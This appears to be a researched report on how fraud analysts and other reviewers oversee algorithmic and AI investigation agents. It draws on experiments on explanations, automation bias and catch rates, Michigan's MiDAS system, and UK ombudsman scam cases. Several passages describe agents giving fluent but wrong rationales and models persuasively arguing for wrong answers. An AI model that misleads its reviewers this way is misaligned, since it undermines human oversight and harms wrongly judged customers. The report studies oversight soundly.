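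The score didn't significantly change the loss, which fell only from 9.5% to 8.9% because the mistakes the analysts avoided were mostly of the cheaper kind, refusing honest customers. The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most money, since they refused few honest customers and missed more than 60% of the frauds. That loss wasn't significantly different from the others, but it shows that accuracy can be a very misleading measure of performance.

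The prices are rough because the researchers couldn't measure *β* from the merchant's data and based *α* on conversations with the analysts. They therefore recalculated the results with *α* from 1 to 6 and *λ* from 0 to 5, and found no combination that produced a significant difference between conditions. The finding that neither the score nor the explanations saved money doesn't depend on the exact prices.

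### More confidence without better decisions

The analysts rated their confidence after each decision. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the share rose to 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. They also gave the information they had a high rating for 54% of orders with the score alone and for 60% to 68% with a real explanation.

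None of the real explanations significantly changed the analysts' accuracy, the share of frauds they caught or the money lost, compared with the score alone. The explanations slowed the analysts down by an average of 6 to 16 seconds per order. Even so, the analysts would probably have told a bank that the explanations helped.

The fake explanations gave similar results to the real ones. The analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the quality of the information even lower than in the first stage, although the same order data was still on the screen. But they didn't escalate more orders. They may have ignored the fakes, which would have been sensible. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end of the experiment.

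An agent's report would be much harder to ignore than a list of six features. An analyst can skip the list and read the order instead, but the report may be the only account of the evidence that the analyst has time to read. Its mistakes may also be harder to notice than an irrelevant house number, since Sharma's agent gave a coherent rationale for each of its wrong verdicts.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they had stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result, while another said they had read and checked each explanation carefully. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier orders, and whether the listed features matched the reasons their own team normally used. These requests seem reasonable, because an analyst can't tell from a list of reasons when to trust the model.

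Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest the score didn't reduce losses because the model probably picks up the same signals as the analysts. If so, explaining those signals in more detail wouldn't help much either. An investigation agent could help more if it found facts the analyst didn't have, but the merchant's analysts could already see the history of the card or account.

### Why the two studies disagree

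The most obvious difference between the studies is the share of fraud. Analysts approve most orders, and an approval is much more likely to be right when 15% of orders are fraudulent than when half are. With the first study's error rates and 15% fraud, accuracy with data alone would rise from 62% to about 77%, almost exactly what the second study found. Accuracy with the score would rise to only about 72%, so the score would still have made the analysts less accurate. The share of fraud therefore explains why accuracy was so much lower in the first study, but not why the score had the opposite effect.

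Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the balanced sample could also have hurt the analysts' performance, because they were used to a queue with much less fraud. A score that meant a modest risk in their normal work would have meant a much higher risk here. If the analysts read the scores as they usually did, that could explain why they missed more frauds when they saw the score, but not why they also refused more honest customers.

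The results also depend on the measure used. In a balanced sample, half of the accuracy figure depends on catching fraud. In the second study, 85% of the figure depended on approving honest customers, which is where the score helped. The improvement was no longer significant when measured by Percent Dollar Regret, which gives missed frauds more weight. But the first study's result looks no better at the merchant's prices. On 1,000 orders of $100 with 15% fraud, its error rates would cost about $39,600 with data alone and $47,100 with the score, compared with $45,000 for approving every order.

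The studies also handled escalation differently. In the first, analysts had to guess on orders they would normally have escalated. In the second, they could escalate these orders, and the researchers assumed that the senior analyst always got them right. This assumption raised accuracy most in the data-only condition, because it had the most escalations. Without the escalated orders, accuracy would still have risen from about 75% to about 82% when the analysts saw the score, so escalation doesn't explain the improvement.

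None of this fully explains the reversal, and chance may account for part of it. The second study deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the real job. The studies agree on what matters most for oversight: the score made the analysts faster, and neither study found that it helped them catch more fraud.

### Three analysts, always in the same order

The three analysts were the whole in-house team available for this work. The researchers tested for differences between orders, not between analysts, so the results are evidence of how these three would probably handle other orders from the same merchant. They are much weaker evidence about analysts at a bank, particularly since even these three differed noticeably in speed.

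The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order (data, then the score, then the explanations), so any effect of practice or boredom is mixed up with the effect of the new information. Some drift seems likely, since they approved 71.7% of orders in the first stage, 80.8% in the second and 85.8% in the condition with irrelevant facts. In all five conditions after the second stage, they caught a smaller share of the frauds than they had with the score alone. The explanations may have made the analysts more lenient, or this may have happened anyway. Practice could also explain part of the six seconds they saved per decision.

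One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were far fewer orders to review in the time available. But the analysts didn't get the feedback on their mistakes that they normally learn from. With feedback, they might eventually have learned which explanations to trust.

The most serious gap in these studies, for judging investigation agents, is that neither measured a catch rate, the share of an AI's wrong recommendations that analysts reject. The model made no recommendations in the review band, so an analyst who approved a fraud there made a mistake without having been given wrong advice. An agent that misjudged the same case would have recommended approval and given its reasons, and these experiments don't show how often analysts would have rejected that advice.

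### Other tests, before and since

Researchers have proposed showing analysts similar past cases instead of a list of features since at least 2019. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) introduced a chart that placed each alert among similar earlier ones, coloured by whether they were fraud. Four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7. The researchers tested its effect on decisions only with simulated users, so the high rating is little evidence that the chart would have improved the analysts' decisions.

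*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), by the same team, measured the decisions of people who were not fraud analysts. In its first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned more than $50,000. Their judgments were correct 61% of the time with a SHAP explanation and 59% without one, a difference too small to matter.

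The fraud experiments involved only three people, but their results fit a broader pattern. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles from many fields and found that explanations only slightly improved the performance of people who already had the machine's advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

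Later work in finance has mostly asked professionals for their opinions or counted the alerts they confirmed. Naik and colleagues' investigators rated drafts of money-laundering reports. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) revisits the merchant's experiment with simulated users in place of analysts.

OCBC's system for suspected money mules is the closest successor. Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn TreeSHAP's results into sentences because the usual charts take some statistical knowledge to read and slow analysts down. This should help analysts read the results faster, but there is less reason to expect better decisions, because the sentences describe the same kind of feature list that didn't help the merchant's analysts.

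OCBC could test this by hiding the summaries for a random half of its alerts. It could compare the analysts' decisions with later police orders to seize money from the accounts, to avoid relying on the analysts' own judgement of who is a mule. The bank already uses these orders to train its model.

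## What happens when people review machine-written findings

No published study appears to have measured how often fraud or money-laundering analysts correct a language-model agent's wrong recommendations. There is a similar gap in research on security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how confidence signals affect these analysts' decisions.

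OCBC comes closest, because its analysts read machine-written narratives about real customers and then decide whether each customer is a mule. They confirmed about 269 of the first month's 302 alerts and rejected about 33. To calculate the share of false alerts they caught, we'd also need to know how many of the 302 customers were innocent. If only those 33 were, the analysts caught every false alert. If they also confirmed 20 innocent customers as mules, they caught 33 out of 53, or 62%. Zhang and colleagues add that analysts used the narratives to judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. A misleading narrative could therefore affect how thoroughly an analyst investigates, as well as what the analyst concludes.

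Catch rates are also hard to define for written reports, because a language model's output can be partly correct, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. In fraud, for example, *FraudSMSWalker* (2026) tested agents that judged whether text messages and the web pages they led to were scams. One model, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 356 correct verdicts, but the evidence it had gathered supported only 56 of them. A reviewer who checked only the verdicts would have missed how weak the investigations were, but one who reversed every poorly supported verdict would have overturned 84% of the correct ones.

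### Reviewing alerts, code and labels

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students on simulated security alerts. Each person classified 16 alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with advice from a GPT-based system. The advice came with one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Changed their first judgement |
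|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| What would have changed the advice | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence level, with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

Of the formats tested, the written rationale is the most like an agent's report. People decided fastest with it, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. These results come from only 96 decisions per format. Nobody worked without advice, so we can't tell whether the advice helped. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report how often the advice was wrong or how often people caught the errors.

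Participants in *MUSE* (2026) supervised language-model agents that analysed data. They succeeded in 50% of tasks when the software gave no explicit warnings about possible mistakes, and in 90% with either of two versions that gave them. The study was small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people can supervise an agent well if something directs them to its possible mistakes.

Reviewers mostly acted on warnings that came with an obvious fix. They more often left warnings unresolved when resolving them required knowledge of the subject or of what a data field meant. This is worrying for fraud work. The OCBC narrative, for example, may have contained this kind of error, giving a customer's age as the age of the account.

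Different reviewers may also object to different things. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two undergraduates independently checked a language model's classifications of 198 passages from equity research reports. One judged 157 fully correct and the other 182. The combined count was 145, presumably the classifications that both students passed. If so, they faulted 53 between them but agreed on only four, when about three would be expected by chance. One student was stricter, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because a student who was only stricter would have faulted most of the 16 that the other did. If fraud analysts differ this much, whether a bank catches an agent's mistake will depend heavily on who reviews the case.

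### Bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest relevant experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The participants received advice from a conventional predictive model, not a language model.

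In the banking version, members of the public had earlier played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. Each banker then picked one borrower to lend to from each of 12 pairs. The banker's pay depended on what one of the chosen borrowers had repaid. The human resources staff chose between workers in the same way, and their pay depended on how many sums a chosen worker had solved.

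About a third of the professionals decided without a model. The others saw grades from one of two models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed both models equally, so the warning seems to have had little effect. But they didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

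The generic model still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people's hiring choices followed the AI's bias more closely. The findings are compatible because advice can bias decisions even if people often ignore it.

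This matters for fraud review because a bank might take frequent overrides as a sign that its analysts are thinking for themselves. Suppose a reviewer overrides the same share *x* of recommendations whether they are right or wrong. The catch rate and the false override rate are then both *x*, and the earlier formula becomes

final error rate = *e* + *x*(1 − 2*e*)

A reviewer who overrides an agent's recommendations at random raises the error rate whenever the agent is right more than half the time. If the agent errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrides 20% of its recommendations at random, the final error rate is 23%.

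The experiment tested whether people would resist advice they knew could be discriminatory. That takes a different skill from noticing that an agent has searched the wrong account. The generic model was unfair but predicted repayment more accurately than the fair one (91.7% against 84.5%), so someone who followed it wasn't necessarily failing to spot a wrong prediction. The results also don't show that the professionals overrode the advice at random.

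In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank that wants its analysts to protect honest customers would probably have to explicitly tell them to do so.

### Seeing the verdict first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. One possible cause is anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees. An analyst who reads "likely fraud" at the top of a report may read the rest looking for reasons to agree.

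*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists did better, but wrong suggestions misled them too.

Accuracy on cases with wrong advice is the closest thing to a catch rate in this literature, though it comes from a very different job. The 40% catch rate in the earlier worked example is near the top of this range, so it may be too high.

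Some of the radiologists may have trusted the AI more than themselves, so their result can't be attributed to anchoring alone. Experiments that change when people see the advice are better evidence of anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's mistakes if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from a person and an AI is more accurate than showing the person the AI's advice. Analysts using the investigation agents described so far start from the agent's report instead of first making their own judgement.

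### When mistakes become rare

A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking. Ruth, the invented analyst, gets about four wrong recommendations in a shift of 80 cases. If the agent were wrong in only 1% of cases, she would get fewer than one. Missed frauds could be rarer still. At the rate estimated earlier for the Ben-Gurion agent, an analyst who read 80 recommended approvals a day would see one missed fraud about every four days.

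*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua with recruiters. Those given a higher-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. The result supports the idea that people pay less attention when the machine is better, but it doesn't show how an analyst's attention changes over months of reading correct reports. We have no comparable measurement for fraud teams.

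Reviewers may become less careful when an agent improves, which could cancel out the improvement. Suppose an agent errs in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors without ever overriding a correct recommendation. Errors remain in 4% of cases. The bank then buys an agent that errs in only 5% of cases, and the reviewer becomes less careful. If the reviewer now catches less than 20% of the errors, more mistakes reach customers than before. The bank could easily overlook this if it tested only the agent, because those tests would show that errors had halved.

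*Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two errors that inattention can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. When an agent wrongly recommends closing an account, the analyst can question the reason it gives, but a report that wrongly recommends approval may contain nothing unusual.

### A convincing account

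Sharma's agent showed that a fluent report can be wrong, and checking such a report doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people long answers from a version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. After their research they were more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong.

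An analyst could mistake confirming the evidence in an agent's report for confirming its conclusion. Suppose the report states that a customer is probably a money mule because large sums arrive and leave on the same day. The analyst opens the account, sees those transfers, and feels surer, but still needs to find out whether there is an innocent explanation, such as the customer having just sold a car and paid for another.

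Better models may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges each heard a language model argue for one answer to a question. The judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made them less accurate because the models had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A bank's agent may defend a false finding by mistake, even though it isn't normally told to defend one.

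Some researchers treat persuasiveness as a strength. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that over 90% of non-experts rated SHAP-based narratives as convincing. SHAP is one of the methods the merchant's analysts tried. Persuasiveness would be welcome if the narratives were always correct and complete, but completeness was a weak point of OCBC's narratives.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a report identifies a particular earlier purchase in Singapore, for example, an analyst can look it up in seconds, but testing a claim that the customer's spending is "consistent with account takeover" would mean redoing most of the investigation.

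### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan has an unusually large real-world record of fraud cases decided by people and software. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for dishonest benefit claims. MiDAS ran on fixed rules, not a language model.

One MiDAS rule spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $500 in every week, including those eight, and flag her claims.

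The system then sent her a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within ten days, it found that she had intentionally committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. The agency could demand its money back and add a penalty of up to four times the amount.

People often quote two error rates for this system, 93% for findings made by the computer alone and 44% for those with some human involvement. Both have a basis in official or court documents, but they come from different reviews. The 93% refers to 22,427 automated findings. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, takes this figure from the plaintiffs' complaint, which credits it to the state's auditor general. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) had already reported 93%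 from a review of only some of the flagged cases.

The 44% comes from a larger review that finished in August 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 fraud findings that claimants hadn't appealed.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
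| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rates to compare are therefore 85% and 44%. The agency didn't divide the cases at random, and those it referred to staff may have been stronger to begin with, so we can't conclude that the investigators halved the error rate. The review also covered only people the agency had penalised for fraud, so cases in which an investigator cleared somebody don't appear in the table. Without those cases, we can't calculate a catch rate or know how many mistakes the staff prevented.

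Investigators left in place many findings that the agency later reversed. It reversed about 9,900 of the findings that had gone to an investigator, or 44%. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, suggests why. Staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the computer, including the rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud.

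Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows how little a person's involvement could change the outcome. An examiner reviewed her file in May 2014 and opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she didn't see it. Because she hadn't replied, the agency found more than a year later that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. An agency witness later testified that examiners had been involved in the decision.

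Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures on the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. A reviewer who accepted the averaging rule would not have corrected this, however carefully they read the case. Another 15% followed new information that the agency got by contacting the claimant, and 7.5% followed information that had arrived after the original decision.

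The agency had said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that these cases already included contact with the claimant. It isn't clear whether that contact always meant more than a questionnaire. If it didn't, the later reversals suggest that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for hearing the claimant's account.

Most of the people who had the fraud findings against them reversed by the agency had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, and neither did an examiner who applied the same rules to the same file. A bank has a similar problem when its records show that a customer passed on stolen money but not whether the customer knew it was stolen.

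CSG Government Solutions, one of the state's consultants, had proposed a different arrangement, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision, an examiner would review it, and any examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. The review would have added a person to each case, but the need for approval would have discouraged examiners from disagreeing, just as requiring a written explanation for every override would.

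### When people do improve on the machine

For some time, the standard summary of research on people working with AI was a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

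The average combined gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Reviewers can therefore improve on a machine, but they mostly did so on tasks where they were already better than it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read new experiments. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI, this time by 0.35. If performance followed a normal curve, a gap of 0.35 would mean that the average team did worse than about 64% of performances by the better party alone. Only 171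 of the 1,955 results could be used for this second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The results also varied a great deal, so a bank can't use them to predict how its own analysts would perform.

A fraud team that reviews a good agent's work may well be worse at detecting fraud than the agent. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 members of the public as advisers on possible investments, some of them fraudulent, and found that the models warned about fraud more consistently. Professional analysts would presumably do better than the public, but a bank shouldn't assume that they will outperform the agent when they have only the agent's evidence.

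*AutoAnalysis* also provides some support for the first view of how to divide the work. Measured against both people alone and the better of the person or the AI working alone, teams did better when the two handled different parts of a task. An analyst divides the work this way by interviewing the customer while an agent searches the records, but not by rereading the agent's report. Teams also gained more over people alone when the AI gave explanations, unlike in the merchant's experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

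An AI agent that reviews its own decisions by rereading the same evidence can introduce more errors than it corrects. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested agent designs on security alerts, including two that reviewed their own decisions. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The reviews often reinterpreted what the agent had already seen. In the redesigned system, a separate agent weighed each proposed decision against an independent challenge and could ask for missing evidence. It corrected 31 errors and made no correct decisions wrong.

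Showing people arguments for both sides has had more mixed results. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, probably because it also made some people doubt correct answers. In fraud review, this would mean that reviewers catch more of the model's mistakes but also reject more of its correct findings.

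Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. This casts doubt on the earlier impression that people were questioning the model and finding its mistakes. Many may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, which can produce higher scores than either would get alone without anyone detecting a flaw in the model's reasoning.

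Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more of what people know. A fraud analyst's advantage could last longer if it comes from information the customer provides, because a model can't learn from training whether a particular cardholder's son is in Singapore. But the agent could also ask the cardholder, as Monzo's already does with its customers, so the analyst's advantage depends on learning something in the conversation that the agent would not.

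## What the customer interview adds

How much a customer interview adds depends on whether the analyst wants to confirm that the customer made a payment, find out whether a scammer is directing the customer, or hear from a customer the bank suspects of fraud.

### Confirming a payment with its owner

If a thief may have used a card, the analyst mainly needs to know whether the cardholder made or allowed the payment. Records can only indicate how likely this is, but the cardholder usually knows. Most cardholders have no reason to lie, although a few falsely deny their own payments to get a refund. Asking this doesn't help detect authorised fraud, because the customer will truthfully say yes.

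Criminals also imitate these calls. *Ombudsman Decision*, from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO), describes how a man claiming to be from HSBC's fraud team phoned a Ms B in October 2025. He told her that the bank wanted to check a €4,000 payment to the United Arab Emirates, then asked her some security questions, which is how a genuine call could also start.

Customers can't confirm that a call is from their bank by checking the caller's number. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937*, a company director says he asked a caller to ring back from a number belonging to his bank, Zempler. The caller, a fraudster, rang back from a number that matched one the director found online for the bank. A bank that phones more customers therefore teaches them to expect calls that criminals can fake. Asking the question in the bank's own app, or having customers call the number printed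 on their card, would be safer.

### Questioning a customer whom a scammer has coached

To learn what a scammer has promised, the bank has to ask a customer whom the scammer may have told to lie.

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints against British banks, and its ombudsmen sometimes listen to recordings of these calls. In one case, *DRN-6149112*, Mr H lost £66,000 to a fake cryptocurrency investment in late 2024. When HSBC phoned him about a £25,000 payment, he said he was buying a car and would first move the money to another account of his own, a "working account" where he would get "cashback". The adviser moved on to the next question without asking about the car. HSBC's advisers were reading from a script focused on a different type of scam, and on some calls they took about ten minutes to ask what the payment was for.

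HSBC argued that Mr H's answers were plausible and confident, and that he would have gone ahead whatever it did. The ombudsman thought a few more questions would have shown that the story was false, particularly because it didn't fit the recent activity on his account. Mr H had just received a large loan, and he had explained an earlier payment to another new recipient as shopping abroad. HSBC had to refund half of the £63,000 he lost from 29 October onwards. He bore the other half, partly because he had misled the bank and partly because the scammer's promise of about £500,000 in seven weeks should have worried him.

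An investigation agent could have helped by showing the adviser the loan and the earlier explanation during the call. Mr H's answers were odd but possible on their own, and much more suspicious alongside the account's history.

The ombudsman in *DRN-6296951* called the case "very finely balanced". Mr L, who was in his seventies, told HSBC that a £20,000 payment was for software and ten months of training for a new business. He had received the payment details by text. When the adviser asked who he was dealing with, she could hear him typing before he named a director of the company. She said ten months was a long time but didn't pursue it.

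HSBC objected that the ombudsman was judging with hindsight. It argued that a man with Mr L's background could well want to try something new, and that someone bad with technology might need ten months of training. The ombudsman accepted that the story was possible but thought it needed checking. Mr L's messages to the scammer suggested he had no more detailed story prepared, and he couldn't have produced an invoice. HSBC had to refund £10,000.

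Better questions may not help if the scammer is coaching the customer closely. In the ombudsman decision *DRN-6193800*, Mr S made six payments totalling about £29,000 from Revolut, a payments app. Revolut questioned him about one payment of £4,500, first on screen and then by phone. He denied that anyone was helping him or that he had installed screen-sharing software, but he seems to have been on a video call with the scammer at about the time Revolut flagged the payment. The ombudsman found Revolut's questions proportionate, but thought it should have asked more about the next payment, of £19,500. Even then, the ombudsman doubted that more questions would have worked, since Mr S had also lied repeatedly to another bank.

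Mr S selected an answer on screen saying that he had heard of the investment from a friend or relative, but said on the phone that he had found the cryptocurrency provider through an online advert. Both could be true, but the difference might have been worth pursuing. An adviser who could see the on-screen answer could have asked him how the two fitted together.

Customers can also mislead a bank in good faith. One customer, Ms T, told her bank that she had confirmed the payment details and had a copy of the landlord's passport. She may well have believed this proved the payment was safe. CIFO judged the bank's questions relevant and tailored, and her answers reassuring.

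Sometimes a conversation could expose a contradiction in the scam. In *DRN-5519982*, a scammer posing as Revolut persuaded Miss O to move money to protect it. An automated warning tailored to her answers didn't stop her. The ombudsman thought a live chat would have stopped her, because she would either have told the truth or wondered why one Revolut employee wanted her to lie to another.

These decisions are good evidence of how bank questioning fails but not of how often it works, because the ombudsman sees complaints from people who lost money and not the calls that prevented a loss. The ombudsman also has to estimate what a better question would have achieved. This is hard enough that in both HSBC cases the service's own investigator had first sided with the bank.

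### Do questions and calls stop scams?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, reviewed how six firms handled romance fraud. In 42% of the cases, victims did not give the true reason for a payment when asked, according to the FCA's *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*. The review covered only 60 cases, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on detecting and responding to romance fraud from PSPs* (2025), so the percentage is rough. But some customers give answers that should alarm the bank. One told staff about plans to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military would supposedly accept no other payment method.

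The FCA found that not all firms trained staff to probe such explanations. It praised one firm that called a victim 11 times over six weeks, whereas most fraud processes plan for a single conversation.

A call may also work even if the customer does not confess, because a customer who already has doubts may need only a good reason to stop. Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) reports that almost one in three scam victims suspected something was wrong but went ahead anyway. Mr L had told his scammer that he felt conflicted.

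The broadest official evidence comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund eligible victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000. In the following year, the monthly value of these scams on Britain's main instant-transfer system was about 21% lower than in 2023.

This seems to contradict UK Finance's figures, which show losses from authorised fraud rising in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the scam happens. For its comparison, Frontier included only scams that victims reported within six months, so it missed many investment and romance scams, where coaching probably matters most.

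Banks told Frontier that specialist teams often had to speak to customers directly to break a scammer's influence. But the banks had also improved their monitoring, warnings and payment controls, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from these conversations. Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although Frontier thinks the general growth of cryptocurrency explains at least part of this.

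### Time to make enquiries

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The suspicion needs an objective factual basis, and an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. The power covers sterling transfers within the UK, but not card payments that a shop initiates.

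The bank can use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It also has to tell the payer why it is holding the money, and the FCA thinks the bank will probably need staff who can answer questions in real time. The bank must cover any interest or late-payment charges an honest customer incurs because of the delay, but not missed investment opportunities.

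An agent's report could help the bank establish its grounds by the deadline. The extra days also give the bank time to speak to the customer a second time, when the scammer may not be on the line.

The power doesn't apply if the bank suspects the payer of fraud. In that case, the bank shouldn't tell the payer about its suspicion, and rules against tipping off suspects may forbid it. An agent's early guess about whether a customer is a victim or an accomplice could therefore affect what kind of conversation the bank has with the customer and how much it can tell them.

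### Hearing someone accused of fraud

British banks report suspected fraudsters to Cifas, a shared fraud-prevention database. A marker there can make it hard to open an account, remortgage a home or get a job that requires a financial background check. To add a marker, the bank needs evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". According to *DRN-6185933*, Cifas guidance on suspected money mules also requires the bank to speak to the customer and to have evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, illegitimate. Payment records seldom show what a customer knew.

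A customer's explanation can change how an investigator reads the same records. HSBC reported a customer, Miss P, for fraud because she had omitted a former address, where she had a defaulted debt, from two account applications. She explained that it was university accommodation, which she considered temporary. The ombudsman in *DRN-5984856* noticed that the address she did give also had a default registered against it, so omitting the other one would have been a poor way to hide her debts. HSBC's credit checks had shown both defaults, but her explanation gave the ombudsman a reason to compare them.

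In *DRN-5946650*, Santander rejected a loan application because the applicant's details matched those in fraudulent applications elsewhere. The bank filed a marker without establishing whether this application was false, and later seemed to accept that the application was genuine. The ombudsman understood why the bank was suspicious but said it should have investigated further. Searching the same databases more thoroughly would probably have strengthened the suspicion.

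Interviewing the customer isn't enough if the bank treats every answer as evidence of guilt. Monzo questioned a customer, Mr M, about £600 that another bank had reported as fraudulent. He said the money was for a friend's car rental. Monzo pointed to inconsistencies in his story and to the £20 he had kept. In *DRN-5652095*, the ombudsman thought the same messages supported his story and noted that confused explanations are common in such cases.

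Hearing the customer can also confirm the bank's suspicion. In *DRN-6185933*, Mr J blamed a stolen, unlocked phone for £10,000 that passed through his account. The ombudsman compared this explanation with the records and noted that a thief would still have needed a passcode or biometric check, and would have had to access a second account in Mr J's name, yet had left Mr J's own money there untouched. The ombudsman decided that HSBC could keep the fraud marker.

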